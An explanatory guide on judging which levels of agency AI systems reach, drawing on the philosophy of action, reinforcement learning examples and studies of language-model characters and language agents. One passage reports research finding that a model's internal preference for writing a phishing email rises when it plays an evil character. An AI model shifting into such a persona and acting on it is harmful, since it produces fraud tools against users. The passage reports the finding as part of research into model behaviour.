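# How to tell whether an AI system is a minimal, intentional or rational agent

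## What agency means and how its levels differ

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the capacity to act, or the use of that capacity. People apply the word to a thermostat that switches on the heating, a bacterium that swims toward food, a program that plays Go and an adult who decides to change jobs. These cases have little in common except that each responds to its surroundings. Philosophers and AI researchers therefore distinguish levels of agency. Some agents only pursue goals. Others act on beliefs and desires, and a few of these can also judge their own motives.

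People disagree about which of these levels AI systems reach. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong objects that the textbook gives no argument for this definition. He notes that sceptics take talk of AI "doing things" no more literally than talk of detergent cleaning stains. An assessor needs to know what each level requires before judging which one a given system reaches.

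### The standard conception of action

The philosophy of action starts from the distinction between what a person does and what merely happens to her. Wong compares someone who raises a hand in greeting with someone whose hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. Only the greeting is an action, though the two movements may look the same.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in 1957, and Donald Davidson, in 1963, explained the difference in terms of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the resulting view the standard conception and identifies two core claims: intentional action is more basic than action in general, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. Suppose you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar still counts as your action because the same event was intentional under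 another description, "turning on the light". Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether the agent can answer the question "Why?" from her own point of view. You can answer it about turning on the light but not about alerting the burglar.

A reason, on this view, combines a goal with an idea of how to reach it, which Davidson identified with a desire and a belief. A belief represents how things are and is false if they are otherwise, while a desire represents how things are to be and moves its owner to make them so. The person at the switch wants to see the stairs and believes that the switch will light them. Davidson at first held that an intention is nothing more than such a pair. Most philosophers of action now agree with Michael Bratman that an intention is a separate state, a commitment that settles what to do, supports longer plans and guides the action once it starts. Someone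 may want to spend Saturday in Paris just as much as in Rome and know how to get to both, but she has no intention to go to either until she settles on one.

Davidson also made a causal claim, which turns the conception into what philosophers call the standard theory. Beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the action, and they must cause it in the right way. He illustrated the second condition with a climber who intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope. The intention unnerves the climber so badly that his hands open. His intention caused the intended result, but he did not act. Similarly, a machine's output may fit a goal perfectly even if no state representing that goal caused the output in the right way.

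### Agency without beliefs or reasons

As an account of all agency, the standard theory excludes a great deal. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, and if he is right, the theory implies that no nonhuman animal can act. In *Agency*, Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) attributes the difficulty to philosophers starting with human intentional action, which makes it hard for them to give a positive account of anything simpler. Physiologists have long separated an animal's flexible, goal-directed behaviour from its reflexes without asking whether the animal has reasons. According to Wong, Tyler Burge applies a similar distinction to single-celled organisms, holding that even some of these act, provided that the behaviour comes from the coordinated working of the whole organism and not purely from one of its sub-systems.

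The same behavior can also have rival explanations. An animal heading for a stream may have a desire, which includes a represented goal, or only a drive, a mechanism that keeps it moving until it has drunk. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives sometimes explain behavior just as well as desires do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that defenders of the standard theory can accept all this if they present their theory as an account of one central kind of agency, intentional agency, and allow that simpler kinds exist. The simplest is minimal agency, which a system has if it pursues goals through its own interaction with an environment. This definition presupposes some goal-directedness, which is the degree to which a tendency to bring about some outcome explains what the system does. It does not require beliefs or reasons.

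Researchers disagree about how little a system needs to do to count as an agent. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), a report on whether AI systems could matter morally, mentions two very broad uses of "agent". One covers anything that senses its environment and responds, including thermostats, and the other covers anything that learns and pursues goals, including a simple program that learns tic-tac-toe. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who wrote about "minimal agency" with living things in mind, set conditions that bacteria meet but that no artificial system of their day did. Anyone using a broad definition also has to allow for how easily people see agency in things. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily ascribe beliefs and desires to geometric figures moving on a screen.

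### Intentional, reflective and rational agency

Above the mere pursuit of goals, Long and colleagues place three more demanding levels.

Intentional agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. It requires states that represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do, and these states must work together to turn perception into behaviour. A database of accurate facts would not be enough if a mechanism unconnected to it chose the system's outputs. Long and colleagues leave open whether such states must also be conscious, and rival theories of belief and desire differ widely in how much they require.

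Reflective agency is intentional agency plus the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this ability separates persons from other agents. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish she didn't. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about another desire. If she wants her concern for her health, rather than the craving, to guide her actions, then in Frankfurt's terms she "identifies" with that concern.

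Rational agency, as Long and colleagues define it, adds the ability to ask whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct. The smoker exercises it when she considers whether the risk to her health is reason enough to stop, decides that it is, and makes it a rule never to buy cigarettes. Each level comes in degrees. Adult humans have thoughts that can be true or false and are logically related to one another, which greatly extends what they can reflect on. Many animals seem to have limited forms of all three levels without such thoughts. The philosopher Leonard Dung prefers to give a system an agency profile, made up of scores on five separate dimensions, instead of assigning it a level.

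Economists, decision theorists and many AI researchers use "rational agent" in a different sense. They mean an agent that chooses coherently, given its beliefs and preferences. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. When outcomes are uncertain, it takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, U(*o*) is the value the agent places on that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. An agent can satisfy this formula without asking whether its preferences are worth having. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that always picks the move with the best expected result is coherent, though it has never assessed a reason. A thoughtful person may revise her principles in response to argument and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Evidence that an AI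 system chooses coherently is therefore not evidence that it governs itself by reasons.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. He distinguishes it from the physical stance, which predicts a thermostat's behaviour from the physics of its circuit, and the design stance, which predicts it from the knowledge that the thermostat was built to regulate a room's temperature. For some systems, neither of these is practical. Someone watching a mouse run from a cat does best to suppose that the mouse sees the cat and fears it, which requires no knowledge of mouse brains. For Dennett, if the intentional stance is what makes sense of a system's behaviour, then the system really is an intentional one.

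Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who reply that an agent must also have internal states with the right contents. On Dennett's view there is no obvious obstacle to artificial intentional agents, but on a realist view it is far from clear that AI systems have the required states. Wong leans toward the realists. He argues that if investigators found no plausible internal basis for a system's apparently intentional behaviour, they would no longer count that behaviour as intentional, however strict the behavioural criteria the system had met.

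### How AI systems learn and choose

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical weight that training adjusts. In supervised learning, every training example comes with a correct answer, and training shrinks the difference between that answer and the network's output. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards instead of correct answers. It comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook describes this as the problem of a goal-directed agent in an uncertain environment. That describes the problem set by the system's designers and leaves open whether the trained system represents any goal.

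Under model-free control, such a system stores a value for each action in each situation, based on past reward, and takes the action with the highest value. It does not represent what the action will lead to. Under model-based control, it predicts the outcomes of the available actions and values those outcomes. These predictions and valued outcomes seem much more like beliefs and desires than stored action values do. A commuter who takes the usual road from habit is like a model-free system, while one who works out a route from a map is like a model-based system. DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, is model-based because it learns a model of the game and uses the model's predictions to plan.

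A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. ("Model" here means a model of language and does not imply model-based control.) Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in making a chatbot. Pretraining, often on trillions of words of text, produces a network that continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adapts the network using sample conversations and people's rankings of its responses. Developers also apply reinforcement learning, above all in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that the finished model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimises errors in next-token prediction.

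A language agent is a language model placed in software that gives it memory, tools and repeated opportunities to act. Voyager, a language agent from 2023, controls a character in the video game Minecraft. It sets itself goals, writes code to achieve them and keeps a library of skills for later use.

### Kinds of evidence

Assessors can draw on three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence can show whether a system adapts its behaviour to goals and circumstances, including unfamiliar ones. Internal evidence can show whether the system has states that carry the relevant information and whether those states drive its output. Developmental evidence, which covers how the system was trained and how its behaviour changed during training, can show what training selected for and therefore what function an internal state has.

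None of these is reliable alone. A model may succeed on a test because the test items were in its training data, so Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence that can be overturned. Internal evidence can also mislead. For example, a language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's internal activations, to detect whether the subject is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased this information and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using it. According to Wong, people who judge by behaviour attribute agency too freely, while those who look for a familiar architecture may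 miss agents with an unfamiliar one.

### What depends on the verdict

If a system acts on beliefs and desires, an observer can predict its behavior in untested situations. For example, it will tend to look for another route to its goal when one is blocked. Responsibility seems to require more than beliefs and desires. Long and colleagues note that it is bad when a hurricane kills someone, but when a rational agent knowingly and willingly kills someone, it is also wrong. Many philosophers hold that only those who can reason about their actions are accountable for them. Moral status is a separate question, because people can have duties to a being that has no duties itself. On one prominent theory of welfare, a life goes better when its owner's desires are satisfied, and some philosophers extend this to beings without consciousness. If they are right, intentional agency might be enough for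 moral status. Many others think moral status requires consciousness, and Long and colleagues claim only a realistic possibility that agency suffices without it.

### What the agents of late 2026 can do

The most widely used measure of what AI agents can do is the "time horizon" developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve relating that time to the system's chance of success. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human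 Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Results were weaker on work that called for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, although the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing them.

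Capability of this kind does not by itself determine a system's level of agency. A time horizon measures which tasks a system finishes, but not whether it weighed predicted outcomes or drew on stored responses to familiar kinds of problem. Finishing long tasks is evidence of goal pursuit, since a system can hardly complete a day's programming without keeping track of subgoals and recovering from its own mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about whether the system can endorse or reject its goals. Time horizons are also no guide to the agency of systems with narrow abilities. MuZero, for example, plans with a learned model of its game but cannot attempt any of METR's software tasks.

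## Deciding which system is being assessed

An assessor first names the candidate agent. People who say "ChatGPT" or "Claude" may mean the trained network, one conversation with it, the character it portrays, or the network together with its memory and tools. These differ in how long they last and what they do, so the same test can give a different result for each.

In 2023, for example, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 residents are each a language agent. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes how the residents work. Each resident starts with a written backstory that sets out its occupation, relationships and goals. Software adds the resident's observations, as English sentences, to a file called the memory stream. The software then sends important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. One resident,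 whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

Whether the party planner has a lasting goal depends on the candidate:

| Candidate | What it is | Does it have the goal of holding the party? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers that training fixed, which all the residents share | No. The same weights plan one resident's party and another's day at work. |
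| One forward pass | A single run through the network, which yields one token | For a fraction of a second at most |
| One conversation | All the passes that handle one prompt and the reply to it | Only during that reply. The software has to supply the goal again in the next prompt. |
| Character | The resident whom the text describes | Yes, for as long as the simulation continues the story |
| Language agent | The model, memory stream and planning software together | Yes, until the party is over or something changes the file |
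| Team | All 25 residents | Doubtful. Many of them contribute to the party, but no shared procedure adopted it as a goal. |

The weights may still have lasting dispositions of another kind. Post-training can make a model inclined to help in nearly every conversation, and this inclination lasts as long as the weights do. Whether a trained-in goal is the system's own depends on the system's training history.

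### What a user is talking to

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users deal with "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the corresponding belief, whether or not it really has that belief.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out how Chalmers chooses between candidate systems. He wants something that does the processing, persists through the conversation, forms a single system and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. The weights meet these criteria poorly because they are an abstract function, do not change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Hardware also meets them poorly, because successive turns of one conversation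 may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may handle many conversations at once.

A more promising candidate is Chalmers's "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. However, some products switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each inherits the conversation so far from the previous one.

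The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. He imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes help the next doctor, but they do not turn her into the previous one, and Birch thinks a transcript does no more for a chatbot. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum reply to Birch, objects that two doctors have different brains and different pasts, whereas two copies of a model have the same weights and have read the same text. Keeling and Street (2026) similarly argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that a second doctor with all the memories and dispositions of the first would presumably be psychologically continuous with him.

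Beckmann and Butlin also point to the network's internal processing. As a language model processes each token, it stores intermediate results and retrieves them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 channels from earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began, and the line ended with that word.

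This gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread. If another server takes over with the same model, it reprocesses the transcript and rebuilds almost identical internal states. If a different model takes over after the words "His hunger", it builds different states and may end the line with "habit" instead. Birch could reply that rebuilding a state is not the same as keeping it. But agency requires less than personal identity does. A goal formed at one step has to guide later steps, and in the rhyming example it did.

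### Models as players of characters

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes the behaviour of language models as role play. A network that can continue any text can portray any character who might appear in one, and what looks like the system's personality belongs to the character. Shanahan adds that the model may play a distribution of characters at once. He and his colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model need not have picked one. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

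If this view is right, a chatbot's statement that it wants something is evidence about the character but may not be evidence that the model wants anything. The view also suggests that characters are too fleeting to be agents. Beckmann and Butlin think some characters have become more stable than this implies. Post-training leads a model to play mainly one character, the helpful assistant, which most users meet by default. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activations of three open-weight models as each played 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant.

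Beckmann and Butlin also describe an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. When the model played the assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but it was high for phishing when the model played an evil character. The preferences thus seem to vary with the character while the weights stay the same. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two more candidates for the system being assessed: a character within one conversation, and a character across all of a model's conversations. An assessor who finds stable preferences in a chatbot should check whether they survive a prompt that changes its character.

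Keeling and Street go further and argue that characters plausibly have minds. They locate a character in the exchange between user and model, so the character can survive a change of model. They contrast conversations with chatbots with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. An observer could predict much of the game by ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but would do better to think about the two players. Keeling and Street deny that a player behind the character would explain a chatbot conversation equally well. Predicting the conversation from the network's calculations is hopeless, so they think the character's beliefs and desires are indispensable. This argument relies on Dennett's account of belief and desire, so it will not persuade realists.

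### Do language agents have a stable identity?

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) urge people to stop treating language agents as normal agents. They argue that agency presupposes a stable identity, and they set four conditions for such an identity. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents. It must remain the same agent during one run, and it must remain the same across separate runs. Its goals and actions must not contradict one another.

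Perrier and Bennett trace the problem to the language model, which keeps no record between calls, chooses its words partly at random, can respond very differently to small changes of wording and deals with the world only through text or similar tokens. Memory and tools help, but in their view memory is "just another form of context", which the model may contradict. When two agents share a model and part of a memory store, it is also unclear whether they are separate agents or two views of one system.

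The lack of memory is a weaker objection than it looks, because a system can store what its model does not. A computer can keep a file even though its processor retains nothing without storage. The Smallville party planner kept its goal in its memory stream, although the model that read the stream kept nothing. Random choice does not settle the matter either. The forum reply to Birch describes someone who gives each of several plans a probability, lets a random device choose and then carries out the chosen plan. If that plan is to go for a walk, the person who walks is still the person who considered the plans.

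The objection that agents are sensitive to wording is harder to answer. People vary too, but Perrier and Bennett reply that a person persists however anyone describes her, and that stable legal practices keep a company in existence. An agent whose goals change when someone rephrases its instructions has nothing comparable to keep it the same agent. Perrier and Bennett call for measurements before, during and after deployment, which would help show how often this happens. Their paper also predates the agents of late 2026. Success at day-long software tasks is good evidence that these agents keep a goal within a run, but it does not show that they would pursue the same goal under a reworded prompt.

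Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the search for a unit. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people grant to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. They note that users disagree about whether the same chatbot is an agent, and warn that calling models agents can help companies shift blame onto the models. The disagreement alone does not show that there is nothing to find. A system that looks for another route when its first one is blocked does so whatever anyone calls it. The warning about blame is more persuasive, because drawing the boundary around the model can leave out the people who wrote its instructions.

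### The Reality Requirement

Even when a candidate is well defined, all its apparent beliefs and desires may come from someone else. A marionette can behave as if it were afraid of a wolf, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. Under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Reality Requirement, a thing has no mental states of its own if, for each of its acts, someone else's beliefs and desires about that act explain it. The requirement also denies mental states to characters in a novel whose author works out what each of them would do.

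Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also apply this test to companies. They conclude that Microsoft does not really have beliefs, though treating it as if it did is useful. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she files them because of her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. The Smallville party planner has a stronger case for having beliefs of its own, because Park and colleagues gave the residents their backstories and wrote the software but did not decide what the planner would say in each conversation.

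The language model inside the agent might be a puppeteer, in which case the beliefs and desires would belong to the model and not the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the case for beliefs and desires is much weaker for a bare language model than for a language agent. They add that if the model does have them, then some AI system still has a mind. That would support their broader claim about AI, but it would not help someone assessing the agent, since the mind would be the model's. Their comparison of the model to a person's cerebral cortex is more useful here. Processes in the cortex explain what a person does, but that does not make the cortex a puppeteer.

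A system that follows a detailed prompt is a harder case. Suppose a shop manager prompts a customer-service agent to answer every message with the same sentence about opening hours. Her beliefs and desires explain every reply, because she wanted exactly that sentence, so the agent fails. If she instead tells it to settle complaints fairly and within the shop's policy, the agent passes, because she has no beliefs about its reply to a complaint she has never seen. Most real prompts fall between these two, and the requirement does not specify how precisely the other party must have the act in mind. An assessor can give the agent situations that the prompt's writer did not foresee. If the agent still serves the prompt's purpose, the writer's beliefs about those particular acts cannot explain them.

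Obedience also causes a problem for the requirement. A soldier who spends all day doing exactly what an officer wants still has a mind. The officer's wishes explain what the soldier does only because the soldier, unlike a marionette, understands the orders. The requirement could make an exception for such cases, but the assessor would then need to know whether the system understands its instructions, which is part of what the assessment is meant to find out.

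### When a team of agents is itself an agent

Philosophers disagree about whether groups can be agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that they can. On their account, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world and states that set its goals, and can act on both together. It must also keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which majority voting does not guarantee. Suppose three coding agents must decide whether to release a software update. They agree to release it only if the tests passed and cover every change.

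| | Did the tests pass? | Do they cover every change? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for release and a majority also rejects the release. The team can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results. It will then release the update even though two of its three members judged that it should not. Someone who knew only what each member thought about the release would predict the wrong outcome. This is why List and Pettit hold that a group can have judgements that do not simply mirror its members' judgements on the same question.

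By this standard, several agents exchanging messages are not yet a group agent. A team is a much better candidate if it keeps a shared record of its goals, has a procedure for settling conflicts and acts on the result. An assessor could replace one member, or give two members conflicting information, and see whether the team still pursues its goal. If one agent makes every decision and the others only carry out its orders, it may be simpler to treat the others as that agent's tools.

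The team in the example could still fail the Reality Requirement. If its members have beliefs, the one that issues the release command presumably believes that the team is releasing the update, just as the lawyer believes that Microsoft is suing. Oddly, this means that a team whose members had no idea what they were jointly doing would have a better claim to a mind than a well-informed team. List and Pettit's account is more useful for predicting what a team will do. The Reality Requirement concerns mental states, so a team that fails it could still be a minimal agent.

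### What to record before testing

Before the first test, an assessor should record:

- The unit. "The assistant character in this model" and "this model with its memory file" are different candidates. The record should give the model's version and note whether the product can switch models during a conversation. For a team, it should list the members and describe how they reach decisions.
- The time span. This may be one reply, one conversation or several weeks of work. The assessor should note what carries over from one session to the next, because a goal that lasts for an hour may disappear when the conversation ends.
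- The tools and memory. The record should state what the system can read, change and run, and who else can edit its memory. Without its memory stream and backstory, the Smallville planner would have no party to plan.
- The prompt. The assessor should keep the full text, including any instructions hidden from the user, and note who wrote it. If the prompt states the goal, the test shows how the system pursues a goal that someone has given it, and the assessor should repeat the test with the prompt reworded and with the goal left out.

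## Testing for minimal agency

After choosing which system to test, an assessor needs to find out whether it pursues goals at all. Philosophers have developed two main families of conditions for this. Organisational conditions concern how a system works, and require that what it does keeps it in existence. Learning-based conditions concern a system's past, and require that it has learned to do things because of what they make possible later. A bacterium meets the organisational conditions but seems to fail the learning-based ones, while the reverse is true of a program that has learned to play video games.

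### Systems that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares earlier definitions and finds that they share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. The paper draws three conditions for agency from this idea: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A bacterium swimming toward sugar, for example, meets all three.

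Individuality means that the system, not an observer, sets its boundary with its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism makes the molecules that the bacterium consists of, including its membrane, which holds them together and keeps the metabolism running. Any of these processes would run down if cut off from the rest. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues insist on this condition to avoid a regress. If an agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on.

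Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. This is hard to state exactly. Energy use is a poor criterion, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence also fails, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for changes that the system makes to the terms of the interaction. If S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment, each affects the other:

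dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Q stands for the conditions under which they interact. So far neither side has a special role. But during some period T, an agent also changes one or more of those conditions, p:

Δp = H_T(S)

The diver does this by jumping, which takes them from firm ground into free fall. The bacterium does it by changing the rotation of its flagella, the threads that propel it. It does not do this when substances merely seep through its membrane.

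Normativity means that the activity serves a norm that comes from the system's own organisation. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the patient's body, but they serve no goal and so are not actions. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey gravity, and the bacterium dies if it keeps failing. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, whether or not anyone observes it. Minimal agency also requires asymmetry. A kitten needs warmth, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting.

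Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. They suggest that a network of habits might qualify if acting on the habits sustains them. But they exclude any system that merely optimises a function someone else has fixed, which is a fair description of most machine learning.

### Learning what pays off later

The learning-based conditions go back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour controlled by thought. On his account, a system acts if an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. If a state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to trigger pecking as a result, the pecking is an action.

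Dennett asked why learning should matter for agency when evolution or design can connect states to behaviour just as well. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, but this mainly restates the intuition that they are not agents. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and that a mechanism becomes its own through learning. He illustrates this with a program that has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program must learn what the arrows mean. As it learns, the outcome depends less on what its designers decided and more on its own experience.

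Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts the learning requirement but argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets them. Training gave it internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these patterns cause it to output "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent.

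What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning; and
2. that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

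AlexNet fails the second condition because its answer about one picture does not affect which picture comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet's training would not take this into account, since training only compares each answer with the correct label.

### A two-step example

Suppose a system can choose between two actions. Action X gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action Y gives a reward of 0 but leads to a second state, where the only available action, Z, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of its size. The value of X is therefore 1, and the value of Y is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

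A learner scored only on immediate payoff tries both actions, records 1 for X and 0 for Y, and settles on X. More practice will not help, because nothing that happens in the second state affects its score for Y.

A reinforcement learner can do better. In Q-learning, a common model-free method, the system keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted payoff from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error:

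R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the payoff it has just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. If all the estimates start at 0 and, for simplicity, the learner corrects each error in full, learning might go like this:

| Episode | What the learner does | Estimate for X | Estimate for Y | Estimate for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
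| 1 | Takes X and receives 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Tries Y, then takes Z and receives 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Tries Y again, then takes Z | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | Prefers Y | 1 | 9 | 10 |

In episode 2 the learner finds out that Z is valuable, but the credit doesn't reach Y until episode 3. The learner also has to experiment, because its estimates favour X after episode 1. From episode 4 on, it chooses Y because of what Y leads to.

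A programmer who knew the payoffs could write the rule "choose Y". The system would earn 10 every time, but it would fail Butlin's test. Y's instrumental value explains why the programmer wrote the rule, but the system itself never used information about that value. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the reinforcement learner also fails, because it has learned only that Y is the right answer.

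To tell these systems apart, an assessor could cut the payoff for Z to 0.5. A reinforcement learner that is still learning will lower its estimate for Y to 0.45 within two episodes and go back to X. The hard-wired system will keep choosing Y, and so will the copy unless someone retrains it. But a reinforcement learner will also keep choosing Y if its developers have turned off its learning, as they often do before release. Butlin still counts such a system as an agent, because its past learning explains its choices. The assessor could then distinguish it from the copy only by checking records of its training. Butlin accepts that, by the same reasoning, a perfect replica, formed by chance in a swamp, of an adult human would not be an agent at first.

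Butlin also excludes a planner that receives a complete model of the environment from its programmer and calculates that Y is worth 9. It has learned nothing, so he considers it too dependent on its designers. This exclusion is harder to accept, because a chess program with hand-written rules for scoring positions looks ahead, finds ways around its opponent's defences and wins, which seems enough for minimal agency. Butlin's test is more convincing for identifying agents than for ruling systems out.

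Reinforcement learning methods can meet the test in different ways. After each episode ends, Monte Carlo control credits each action with the payoffs that followed, without representing which state the action led to. R-Max, a model-based method, learns what each action leads to and compares sequences of actions several steps ahead. Butlin (2023) suggests in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search ahead in this way may even act for reasons, which goes beyond minimal agency.

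### Applying the conditions

The table applies both families to a bacterium and six artificial systems. Some of the verdicts are the philosophers' own, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| System | Organisational conditions | Learning-based conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Met | Apparently not met, if evolution and not learning fixed how it responds to sugar |
| Thermostat | Not met. The owner sets the temperature, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. | Not met. It learns nothing. |
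| Image classifier | Not met. Its designers chose the categories and the measure of error. | Not met. It learns, but not from the effects of its outputs on later inputs. |
| Game-playing learner | Not met. Its designers chose the score as its goal. | Met |
| Plain language model | Not met | Borderline |
| Chatbot trained with reinforcement learning | Not met | Met within a reply, but less clearly across a conversation |
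| Language agent | Not met, though it is partly the source of its own activity | Met in at least some designs |

The game-playing learner is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning. It received screen pixels as input and changes in the score as reward, and it reached human level. A move in these games may earn nothing immediately but still be necessary for a high score later, like Y in the two-step example.

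The LessWrong forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* draws a similar contrast but treats it as a matter of degree. The scale runs from a predictor that is graded immediately after each prediction to a system that needs thousands of intermediate steps to earn any reward. A scale fits the language models in the table better than a yes or no.

### Language models and chatbots

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the organisational conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They argue that language models don't maintain themselves, since people and other machines maintain them. They also find it unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network's operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. As for normativity, developers choose the error that training reduces, and no reply puts the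 model's existence at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros call such models "purpose-structured" because the purposes of the people who wrote the training text shape what the models produce.

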